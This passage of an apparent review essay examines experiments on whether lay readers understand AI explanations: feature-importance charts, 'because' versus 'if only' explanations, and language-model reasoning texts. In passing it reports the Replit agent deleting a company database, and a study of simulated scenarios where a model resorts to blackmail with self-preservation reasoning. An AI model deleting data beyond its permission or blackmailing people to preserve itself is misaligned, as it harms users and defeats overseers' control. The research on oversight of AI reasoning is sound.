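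The groups also received different instructions. All participants read that the quiz would test whether the chart contained enough information, but only the chatbot groups read that their goal was to identify what the explanation could and could not provide, and saw suggested questions about its limits. Some of the improvement may have come from these instructions rather than the conversation. A group that read the same instructions and a fixed list of limits, without a chatbot, would have separated the two effects.

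The chatbot groups also spent longer on the study, averaging 15.7 and 16.2 minutes, compared with 10.1 for people without a chatbot. The extra practice could account for part of their gain over that group. But it can't easily explain why the full system did better than the statement of limits alone by 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves, because the average times in those two conditions differed by only half a minute.

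No group received the second explanation without the statement of limits. The experiment therefore shows that a second explanation adds something to a statement of limits, but not whether the statement is necessary. The researchers left this condition out because the earlier chatbot, which gave a second explanation without stating limits, had failed to correct the interviewees. Nine interviews without a comparison group are weak evidence for that choice, and adding a group of 50 people would have answered the question.

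Participants who had learned about the limits of the feature-importance chart understood it better than those who had seen the chart alone, but rated it as less detailed. Adding the second explanation removed this difference in ratings. A bank that chose its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore drop a plain statement of limits, even though it improved understanding.

People may fill gaps in written accounts of harm in the same way. Someone who read the Replit agent's confession might infer that calmer instructions would have saved the database, though nothing in the confession supports this. The experiment can't show how common such mistakes are, and it doesn't address the separate mistake of treating a pattern in a model as a cause in the world.

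### Do clearer explanations mislead more?

In their earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues had already found that lay readers have trouble with gaps in explanations. They asked 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, to imagine a home health system that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each input was to the model as a whole, a map showing how one person's prediction changed with two inputs, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it could not.

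When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85 percent of answers were correct for the map, 68 percent for the importance chart, 53 percent for the counterfactual and 50 percent for the model itself. When it did not, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39 percent recognised that the information was missing. For example, many saw that an input was important to the model and inferred that increasing it would raise the predicted risk. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four.

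The data only partly support the researchers' conclusion that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. People noticed the gaps significantly more often with the counterfactual than with the two clear charts, which fits the conclusion. But the formula or tree was also hard to understand, and people overlooked its gaps about as often as they did with the clear charts. Some people may also have chosen "cannot infer" for the counterfactual because it confused them, which would make them look more careful than they were.

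A firmer result is that participants who better understood what an explanation showed were no better at noticing what it left out. Those with a background in science or technology scored higher on what the explanations showed, but their background had no significant effect on noticing what was left out. The study also found that people who misread explanations were overconfident, though this was statistically clear only for the importance chart and the model itself.

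### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related kind of overconfidence, the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something complex works in more detail than they do. People typically lower their estimate of their understanding when they have to explain something such as a crossbow or the tides. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capitals, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know them.

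In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people using feature importance. Participants played private lenders on a website and saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table. Each request had a predicted risk of default, and red or blue shading showed how much each fact about the request had raised or lowered that prediction. Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, were supervised by video call, and 107 took part online on their own. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test and then saw their results. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

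The supervised group's average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.60 after they explored the table to 3.73 at the end. The online group's average was 4.33 before they saw any explanations, rose to 4.75 with the explanations, and fell to 3.64 after the test results. The lower ratings seem more realistic given the test scores. On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have produced about 1.9.

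Nearly half of the supervised participants lowered their rating after writing their explanation, as the psychological research would predict. The online participants, who spent less time on every step, showed no significant drop until they saw their marks. A bad mark would lower most people's opinion of their understanding in any subject, and no group took the test without seeing explanations. The study is therefore good evidence that people overrated what they knew, but weaker evidence that this was because of the explanations, which added at most 0.42 to a rating that was already too high.

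Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the low test scores. They understood the shading for individual loans but found it hard to decide which patterns applied generally. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another fact, such as the applicant's gender, also mattered. Some assumed that increasing a feature would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. These participants had many loans to compare, whereas Xuan's interviewees saw ICE curves for only one applicant, Alex, and still expected them to hold for others.

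### Readers who do not ask

The Explanation Navigator corrects people in response to their questions, so overconfidence is a particular problem for it. Someone who is sure that a steep curve means an important feature has little reason to ask whether it does.

Chatbots may also increase people's confidence in the AI system. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) found that people understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when they used a chatbot rather than a dashboard of explanations. Both groups relied on the system too much, especially when a large language model powered the chatbot. The paper suggests the illusion of explanatory depth as a possible cause. The finding on understanding doesn't contradict the interviews about Alex, which examined whether people understood the limits of an explanation rather than the AI system.

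Some of these gains may not require a chatbot. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people charts from a model that predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. The study compared a chatbot with a fixed page of written questions and answers. After this help was removed, participants answered about 48 percent of questions about the model correctly and identified about 33 percent of its weak spots, both clearly above chance. The study found no difference in performance between the two kinds of help, though a sample this small could easily have missed a moderate one.

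Participants in that study could ignore the help, and Kruschel and colleagues reported only modest use of it. In the Explanation Navigator experiment, people couldn't continue until they had asked their five questions. They asked about 12 questions in total, only slightly more than the required ten, so the experiment gives little idea of how many a loan applicant would ask at home, if any.

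## Do people understand "because" better than "if only"?

Many readers will never ask a follow-up question, so the wording they see first matters a lot. The bank in the earlier example could give its applicant a causal explanation ("because your balance was too low") or a counterfactual one ("if your balance had been $14,000"). Psychologists have compared the two in experiments, mostly using an imaginary app that assesses whether someone has drunk too much to drive. People tend to prefer the counterfactual, but they don't always learn more from it.

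### What each form brings to mind

Psychologists who study reasoning, among them Ruth Byrne of Trinity College Dublin, hold that people picture different things when they hear a causal explanation ("because") and a counterfactual one ("if only"). When people hear that Sarah is over the limit because she drank four units of alcohol, they initially picture only that situation. When they hear that she would have been under the limit if she had drunk three, they picture both the real evening with four units and the imagined one with three. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes eye-tracking research that fits this account, in which people looked at a single image on a screen when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual.

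Having both situations in mind makes some inferences easier. Take the rule "if Sarah drank three units, she was under the limit", and suppose a breath test shows she was over. It follows that she didn't drink three units, but many people miss this. They are more likely to see it when the rule is a counterfactual, because they have already pictured her drinking some other amount and being over the limit. But picturing both situations takes more effort. When people reflected on an imagined bad event, they came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. People also take longer and make more mistakes when working out whether a system's recommendation would change than when predicting the recommendation.

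The two forms also draw attention to different facts. People who explain what caused a car crash tend to mention the drunk driver, while people who imagine how it could have turned out differently tend to mention background conditions, such as the victim's choice of route home. For the Replit deletion, a "because" explanation would naturally mention the agent's commands, and an "if only" explanation would mention the missing development database. Changing the form of an explanation may therefore change which facts it mentions, so experiments comparing the two forms have to keep the facts the same.

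Neither "because" nor "if only" stops readers from bringing in other factors they know about. In one of Byrne's early experiments, people read that if there was a lightning storm, there was a forest fire, and that there was a lightning storm. Most concluded that there was a fire. Far fewer did when they also read that if there were dry leaves on the ground, there was a fire, since lightning no longer seemed enough. Similarly, someone who reads that Sarah was over the limit because she drank four units may remember a friend who drank four with a large meal and was fine, and decide the explanation is wrong.

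People also discount one cause when they learn of another. They stop thinking the sprinkler wet the lawn once they hear that it rained, although both could have done so. For the same reason, a loan applicant who knows that the bank dislikes short employment histories might dismiss a letter that attributes the decision to her balance.

### The drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues tested the two forms on 127 people recruited through Prolific. Participants judged whether each of 40 people was over the legal limit to drive, based on gender, weight, units of alcohol, time spent drinking, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. After each judgement they saw an app's answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk three units instead of four. Another group saw a causal explanation, such as "Sarah is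 over the limit because she drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the answer. All three groups then judged 40 new people without answers or explanations. Half of the people were over the limit, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both halves | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
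| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations were significantly more accurate than people given none, but they got only about four more of the 80 cases right. The accuracy of people given causal explanations did not differ significantly from that of either other group. The two forms of explanation may still differ, because the published averages and spreads are compatible with a true difference anywhere between about 1.5 points in favour of causal explanations and 6 points in favour of counterfactual ones.

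The preference was much clearer. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more. They rated causal explanations slightly below no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. One item on the satisfaction scale was "From the explanation, I understand how the app works", so the scale partly measures self-rated understanding. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation might make people feel better about a system without teaching them anything about it. They cite an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and others with an app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative believed they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no more accurately than people without explanations and tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

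In the drink-driving experiment, people had a good reason to prefer the counterfactual. The table of facts already showed that Sarah had drunk four units, so people learned from the causal explanation only which of the five facts to look at. The counterfactual added that three units would have been acceptable, which places the limit for someone like Sarah between three and four. The two explanations therefore differed in how much information they gave, as well as in whether they used "if" or "because". A causal explanation with the same information might have been just as popular, for example one stating that Sarah is over the limit because she drank four units and someone like her can drink only three.

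### Why yes-or-no facts were easier

Between the first and second halves of the experiment, people improved on cases about gender and stomach fullness but not on cases about weight, units and drinking time. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical inputs, with two possible values each in this app. The other three are continuous, and drinking time alone took 60 values in the experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest that software should base counterfactual explanations on categorical inputs where possible. They expect people to find it easier to understand that a credit score must change from "bad" to "good" than that it must rise from 3.4 to 4.6.

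The experiment supports this advice less than it first seems to. The pattern did not depend on which explanation people saw, and the control group saw no explanation. The pattern shows that people learned some facts more easily from examples, but not that they found explanations mentioning those facts easier to understand.

How the researchers chose cases also made the categorical questions easier. They kept a case about gender only if changing the person's gender would change the app's answer. Women reach a higher blood alcohol level than men of the same weight who drink the same amount, so in these cases everyone over the limit must have been a woman and everyone under it a man. In the second half, the app told participants which fact to consider. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could answer all eight gender questions correctly without understanding anything else, and a similar rule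 worked for full and empty stomachs. No rule that simple worked for weight, because the weight at which the answer changed depended on the other four facts.

The advice may still be sound, because people rarely change continuous quantities such as time or speed when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided. But a stronger test would use cases where the simple rule fails, such as women under the limit and men over it.

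### Predicting the system or deciding for oneself

People may use an explanation to predict what an AI system will do next or to decide what to do themselves. Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, tested these uses separately in four experiments with 731 people. Participants read either that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, or that she was under the limit because she drank few units. The explanations contained no numbers this time, which made the information in the two forms more nearly equal. Every group received explanations, so the experiments can show which form worked better but not whether either was better than no explanation.

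Some participants used the drink-driving app, and others used an app that assessed whether chemicals were safe to handle. The two apps used the same numbers and made the same decisions, but the chemical app replaced "weight" with "occupational exposure limit" and "units" with "pH". If people did better with the drink-driving app, it was because they already knew something about alcohol.

Participants saw 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases on their own. In two experiments, they predicted the app's decision. In the other two, they imagined that the facts applied to them and said whether they would be willing to drive or handle the chemical. For each task, one experiment used an app that was always right and the other used an app that was always wrong. The percentages below show how often people's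 answers matched the app's across both forms of explanation. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task | Drink-driving app | Chemical app | Which form produced more matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a correct app | 66% | 56% | No difference found |
| Decide for oneself, correct app | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual |
| Predict an incorrect app | 42% | 52% | No difference found |
| Decide for oneself, incorrect app | 43% | 53% | No difference found |

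All the drink-driving cases were close to the legal limit, which kept the scores low. Even so, after 16 explained examples, people predicted the app's output in the chemical cases only slightly better than chance. That is discouraging for anyone who expects lay overseers to learn an unfamiliar system from such examples.

When people predicted the decisions of a correct app, they again rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, although these explanations improved neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This happened with both apps, so it doesn't depend on knowing about alcohol.

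### More accurate, or more willing?

When people decided for themselves, those who had read counterfactual explanations matched the correct app more often. This may be because people use counterfactuals about their own lives to plan, and so make better use of them when the decision is their own. For example, someone who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" may decide to study more next time.

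The detailed results suggest a less comforting interpretation. When the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, the counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the causal group. When the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe, it was about 8 points less accurate. (These are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.) Participants had only two possible answers, so the counterfactual group must have chosen to go ahead more often, both when it was legal or safe and when it wasn't.

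Half of the cases were of each kind, so the gain and the loss combine to an overall advantage of roughly 3.5 points, or about half a case in 16. That figure weights both kinds of mistake equally, although driving over the limit may kill someone and taking a taxi needlessly only wastes some money. If the aim is to prevent harm, the causal explanations may have been better.

Celar attributes this pattern to explanations having more effect when they mention the bad outcome. The counterfactual mentions it when the person was under the limit ("would have been over the limit if..."), and the causal explanation mentions it when the person was over. That may be right, but it is hard to see how it would work here, because participants made their decisions about new cases without explanations, and everyone had earlier read explanations of both outcomes. A difference in willingness to go ahead is a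 simpler explanation of the same numbers, although nobody has tested it directly.

The advantage was also uneven. Counterfactual explanations led by more than five points on eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations on six. The experiment excluded 49 people because of strong beliefs, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. This made sense because they might have refused to drive in every case, but the results therefore don't cover the most cautious people.

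### When the app was wrong

In the experiments with an incorrect app, every decision and explanation was the reverse of the truth. For example, a participant might read that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. Users of the drink-driving app rated such explanations as much less helpful than users of the chemical app did. They also disagreed with the app more often than they agreed. This was a good result for those making their own decisions, because they matched the app 43 percent of the time and so were right 57 percent of the time.

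People who used the chemical app had no reason to find the reversed explanations strange, and their answers were close to guesses. Neither form of explanation helped them more. Replacing "because" with "if" is unlikely to help an overseer who doesn't know the subject catch this kind of error. But an app that is always wrong is an extreme case, and people might respond differently to one that makes occasional mistakes.

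### How people choose between competing causes

People explaining a harm often have to choose between several possible causes. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Trinity College Dublin, reports 13 experiments with 2,756 people. Six of the experiments examined how people choose between explanations. Participants preferred to explain symptoms by a disease treatable with medication rather than one with no known treatment. Being treatable is a poor reason to believe that a patient has a disease, so participants seem to have favoured the cause whose consequences someone could control.

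They favoured simplicity even more strongly, choosing a simple explanation with an untreatable disease over a more complex one with a treatable disease. Counterfactual explanations reduced this preference for simplicity, which fits the idea that counterfactuals make people consider more than one possibility. If the result carries over to incidents, a counterfactual could help an overseer who has settled too quickly on a single cause, such as panic in the Replit case. An overseer might also prefer a cause because it has an obvious fix, and miss one that would be expensive or impossible to repair.

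Two further experiments used a mock decision app to compare counterfactuals ("if you had saved more, the bank would have approved the loan") with *prefactuals*, which describe how things could turn out differently in the future ("if you save more, the bank will approve the loan"). People understood the app equally well with either, and were equally satisfied. A bank can probably use whichever sounds more natural, though only a bank that uses the prefactual makes a promise it might later have to keep.

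In the same two experiments, people's accuracy depended on whether they reasoned from causes to effects or from effects to causes. *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (Byrne, 2024) also distinguishes prediction from diagnosis when discussing people's preference for simple causes. The participants who predicted the drink-driving app's decisions reasoned from causes to effects, since they knew what the person had drunk and had to work out the result. Someone investigating an accident knows the result and has to work backwards, so a form of explanation that helps with one task may not help with the other.

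In Dai's last five experiments, participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble that was usually equally good on average. People usually prefer certainty when such a problem describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes lives lost. Participants switched to the less typical choice when an AI system proposed it with a counterfactual explanation. Without the explanation, they seldom switched for an AI system and were more willing to switch for a human expert. Counterfactuals can therefore increase reliance on an AI system, which may be dangerous when its advice is bad. Switching is not a sign of better understanding, because the options were usually equally good.

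### When a fact about the model becomes a belief about the world

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate counterfactual explanation. Xuan's interviewees, for example, wrongly assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. An applicant who reads that the bank would have approved her loan if her balance had been larger may also conclude that a larger balance makes people more likely to repay. But the model has learned only that the two went together in past data, perhaps because a steady job leads to both.

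*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested for this mistake in two experiments with 364 people. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine facts about him. Some, such as having an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as owning an office plant or a smart watch, seem irrelevant. Others still, such as renting a penthouse or wearing expensive clothes, are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

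The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The second group learned that an AI system had used the nine facts to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each fact, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

All participants answered two main questions about each fact on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was whether they would expect employees with, say, an office plant to have a higher salary, which shows whether they think the fact predicts salary. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of increasing his salary, which shows whether they think it causes a higher salary. The experiment relies on this distinction, since a fact such as renting a penthouse can predict a high salary without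 causing it.

The people who saw counterfactual explanations recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. Yet they did not rate the facts as significantly better predictors of salary than did the people who saw only the system's prediction. The explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes a higher salary, but not about what predicts one. Their recommendations were stronger for most of the nine facts, but not for an advanced degree or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already thought that these affected pay.

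The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report η² = 0.03, which means that about 3 percent of the variation in people's ratings was associated with the group they were in. They do not express the effect in points on the 100-point scale. A small average shift can still matter if a bank sends the same explanation to a million people, but it doesn't mean that most participants came to believe that office plants had an effect.

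### How well a warning worked

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new people, half of whom also read a warning. For those who saw explanations, it began "AI systems learn correlations in data" and added that a factor linked to higher salary does not necessarily cause it. It then stated that the explanations described these correlations, not the causes of a higher salary. This half saw the warning on a separate page before they began, and again before the questions.

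Counterfactual explanations again led to stronger recommendations when people saw no warning. With the warning, recommendations fell to about the level of the groups that had seen only the system's prediction, so the warning appears to have removed the effect the explanations had added. But Tešić and Hahn's detailed comparisons show that people who had seen the prediction, the explanations and the warning still recommended the changes more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI. In this experiment, learning that an AI system used a fact was enough to make people more inclined to act on it, and the warning had no clear effect on that.

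It is also unclear how well people understood the warning. They read it just before they answered, so they may have remembered it only briefly or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Recommendations fell for almost all the facts, so the warning may have made people more doubtful in general without teaching them to tell causes from correlations. A better test would check, a week later, whether people reject the office plant but still recommend the degree.

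The experiments also don't show that this problem is particular to counterfactuals, because neither showed participants a causal explanation, such as that the system predicted a low salary because Tom had no office plant. That might have misled people just as much, or more, since it contains the word "because". The counterfactuals also told participants that each change on its own would take Tom past £30,000, while people who saw only the prediction did not learn whether a fact counted for or against him. Some of the shift may come from this extra information. The information can't easily explain the whole shift, because learning how a fact affects the prediction should also have made that fact seem a better predictor.

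### Choosing a form for an account of harm

When overseers need to predict what a system will do, whether an explanation uses "if" or "because" matters less than whether it contains useful information. It should state how much of something would have changed the decision, as in the example of Sarah's three units. For a person who wants a different result next time, such as a loan applicant, a counterfactual is the natural choice because it answers her question directly. It should come with a plain statement that it describes the bank's model and may not describe what makes people repay.

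Weak evidence favors "because" explanations when going ahead could hurt someone, as they may have made people less willing to drive or handle chemicals. A caseworker deciding whether to accept a recommendation might benefit more from an explanation that compares it with the answer she would probably have given. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares explanations that list every feature behind a system's choice with explanations of how that choice differs from the one a person would probably make, using a recommendation for physical exercise as its example.

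An investigator usually needs both forms. "The agent deleted the records because it ran these commands" describes what happened, and "the records would have survived if the company had used a separate database" describes a safeguard. Jurors also need counterfactuals for the but-for test, and counterfactuals can change how much blame people assign. The investigator should make clear whether each "if" is about the world or a model. The database sentence is about what would have protected real records, so readers are right to take it as causal. But suppose a hospital's software failed to flag a patient who then died, and a report states that it would have flagged her if she had had two earlier admissions. That claim is about the software, and it doesn't mean that earlier admissions would have made her sicker.

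The evidence for these recommendations is narrow. Most direct comparisons of "because" and "if only" explanations come from one group of researchers in Dublin, who used variations of the same app. Their participants read one-sentence explanations of dozens of similar cases, while a juror may read many pages about a single accident with several causes. Tešić and Hahn suggest that counterfactuals combining several factors might mislead people less about causes, but they did not test this, and such explanations would take more effort to read.

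A direct test would explain the same incident to one group with "because" and to another with "if only", using the same facts and amount of detail. A third group would receive both explanations, since a good incident report would normally include both. The test would then ask people what happened, what would have prevented it and what should happen next.

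## Can readers tell from an AI system's written reasoning what led to what?

The drink-driving app explained each answer in one sentence, but a language model's reasoning text can run to hundreds of sentences, joined by words such as "so", "wait" and "therefore". An overseer who wants to know why the model gave its answer has to work out which sentences led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether educated adults can do this. Participants answered 29 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

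### Influence as a change in what comes next

A language model computes each new word from the question and the text it has already written. No other information passes from one word to the next. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with only enough time to read the board and add a word before the next loss. Erasing a sentence from the board may change what the person writes next, even if the sentence looked unimportant.

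The test of influence uses the same idea. Take a sentence *t* in the reasoning text and an earlier sentence *c*. Delete *c*, keep everything else before *t*, and have the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differs in meaning from *t*, then *t* causally depends on *c*. In slightly simplified notation:

*c* → *t* if and only if *M*(*q*, *T*) ≉ *M*(*q*, *T* without *c*)

Here *q* is the question, *T* is all the reasoning text before *t*, *M* gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The definition excludes the sentence directly before *t* because the model would write that sentence again if it were removed.

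The researchers made the models always choose the most probable next word, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or lower counted as a change, a rating of 8 or higher counted as no change, and the researchers discarded everything in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found the model had judged all of them accurately.

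### The sprint question

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance, which is 540 metres. After six steps of reasoning, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier steps, if deleted, would have changed that sentence.

| Option | Step in the reasoning text | Next sentence without it |
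|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | Same meaning |
| B | Restates the problem, including the 60 metres | Same meaning |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "So first, maybe I should find ..." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | Same meaning |

The right answer is C, although it contains no information about James. B is tempting because it contains the 60 metres, but the model could still get that number from the question, which the researchers left in place. The researchers even gave participants the start of the alternative sentence as a hint.

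Levy and colleagues don't explain why C mattered. Without it, the model began planning a calculation, so C may have made the model more likely to list the facts one by one instead. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) supports the general idea that a sentence can matter by steering the reasoning that follows. It identifies influential sentences by measuring attention, which is roughly how heavily a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Many of these sentences planned or reflected on the work without adding facts or calculations.

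### How 80 people did

The participants were 80 people from Prolific with at least a bachelor's degree and English as their first language. Each answered the same 50 questions in about an hour and could earn a bonus for a high score. The questions came from 30 reasoning texts that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving 15 school mathematics problems. Each question offered one influential step and three that the researchers drew at random from the steps without influence.

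The average score of 29 percent is about two more right answers in 50 than guessing would give. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. People with a background in science or technology scored 28 percent and others 30 percent. Master's degrees, frequent use of AI and familiarity with reasoning text made no significant difference either. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer did no better. Everyone had a degree, so the study can't show how less educated overseers would do, though its results give no reason to expect them to do better.

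On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, which would almost never happen if they were just guessing. They evidently shared an idea of how the text worked, but it was often wrong. The most popular answer was correct for 40 percent of those 25 questions, and also for 40 percent of all 50. The paper's abstract gives 42 percent for the questions with high agreement, and the revised version of 28 August 2025 still contains both figures. If there were 25 such questions, the 42 percent must be a mistake, because it would mean the most popular answer was correct on 10.5 of them.

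The common wrong answers suggest that people looked for a sentence on the same subject as the target. In a problem about a renovated house, the target was "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." Most people chose an earlier sentence that said much the same thing, but deleting it made no difference. The sentence that introduced the 150 percent increase in the house's value was the influential one. In another problem, the model worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose a calculation. But when the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see", 17 steps before the target, the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

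Scores also differed between models. People got 38 percent right for DeepSeek-R1 but 21 percent for Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. With two models and about 25 questions for each, it is hard to know whether DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is easier to understand or the questions based on it happened to be easier.

### Is deleting one sentence a fair test?

Deletion can miss an influence when the same information appears elsewhere. In the sprint question, the model may well have used option B, but the same information was also in the question. The but-for test has the same weakness. If two fires reach a house together and either would have destroyed it, neither counts as a cause under the test. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a related result. Even when researchers cut off a model's reasoning just before the point where it seemed to settle on its answer, the model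 could work out the answer again from the remaining text.

Levy and colleagues accept that asking about one direct dependency simplifies how the steps influence one another. They also told participants that all the other steps would stay in place, so it was fair to mark B wrong as a prediction. But someone who chose B may have understood where the 60 metres came from and failed only to predict how a language model would react to an unusual edit.

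The test also doesn't measure how large an influence is. Suppose a model is 51 percent likely to continue one way and 49 percent likely to continue another. A deletion that shifts each figure by two points reverses the order, so a model that always picks the most likely option will write something different. Readers could hardly be expected to foresee that. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) recommends having the model continue many times from the same point, which shows how far the probabilities move. The paper reports that artificial edits to reasoning text had small and unstable effects compared with this resampling. Its method also deals with repetition by resampling until the removed content stops reappearing later in the text.

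A different sentence doesn't have to mean different reasoning, either. The researchers screened out rewording, but in a problem comparing two investments, the target sentence was "Let me write that down step by step." When they deleted it, the model went straight to the first investment. The two sentences differ in meaning, yet both could easily begin the same calculation. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) avoids this problem by checking whether the answer changes. It also keeps the text coherent by slightly altering the numbers in a step instead of deleting the step, but a filler sentence such as option C has no numbers to alter.

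### Which steps change the final answer?

An overseer usually cares more about the final answer than about the next sentence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by its effect on that answer. They had the model finish the problem 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's *advantage* is the change in the probability of reaching the model's original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

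Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it moved the probability by more than ten points. In their main tests, which used a small model with its separate reasoning mode switched off, under 2 percent of steps were consequential. They then trained other language models to identify those steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5 percent of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent were when it was right. About 2 percent of steps picked at random would have been consequential.

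No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure human understanding. But its results make it less likely that Levy's participants failed only because they lacked skill or practice. The written reasoning may leave out much of the information about which steps matter. Similarly, readers couldn't interpret the steep ICE curve without knowing how the software had drawn it.

The better result for wrong answers may be of limited help to overseers, even though they mostly investigate failures. In wrong answers, the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, as though the model had made its mistake at the end. An investigator who found that step would know where the text went wrong but not why.

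Du and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that easy problems are good for studying influence. The models' responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, but fewer responses did on the collection of school mathematics that Levy's team used. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved every problem in Levy's test, so they might have reached the same answers after most of the deletions. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the links between steps. They expect similar results in other subjects, but this has not yet been shown.

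### Results from other readers

In *GPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason better, 50 college students did much better. For each of five problems, they picked which of four steps was most critical to the final answer. The paper's own method had identified one of the four as critical, and between 44 and 88 percent of the students chose it, depending on the problem. The question was more natural than Levy's because it was about the answer instead of the next sentence. But five problems are too few to show that people can generally find the important steps, and the "correct" step was only as reliable as the method that chose it.

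In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out the reasoning of the model GPT-5. They asked 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was low, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers did not mark the choices right or wrong because they considered the correct dependencies too hard to define unambiguously. If readers disagree this much about a text of about four steps, some of them must be mistaken about which step mattered most, unless several steps mattered equally.

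The same people were much better at checking whether the reasoning was sound. When the researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in plain step-by-step text, people located it 95.5 percent of the time, and they reported errors in 7.7 percent of the correct texts. With a layout that put a plan first, they located only 57 percent of the errors and reported errors in 19 percent of the correct texts, although slightly more people preferred this layout overall. Each person judged each layout only once, so the percentages are rough. Still, people can evidently use reasoning text to check an argument even when they can't use it to work out what the model did.

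None of these tasks involved harm. The closest evidence comes from Macar, who examined simulated scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail. Macar found that sentences about self-preservation, which sometimes appear in the reasoning text, had little causal effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone. An overseer would naturally take these sentences as the motive. A juror who saw such a text in evidence could also understand it correctly and still be wrong about what caused the blackmail.

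### When the text leaves out the real reason

In the cases so far, the influential sentence was in the text, but readers overlooked it. Reasoning text can also leave out what drove the answer, and then careful reading won't reveal it. The bank's letter in the earlier example had the same fault, because it gave the applicant's balance as the reason although her age had counted most.

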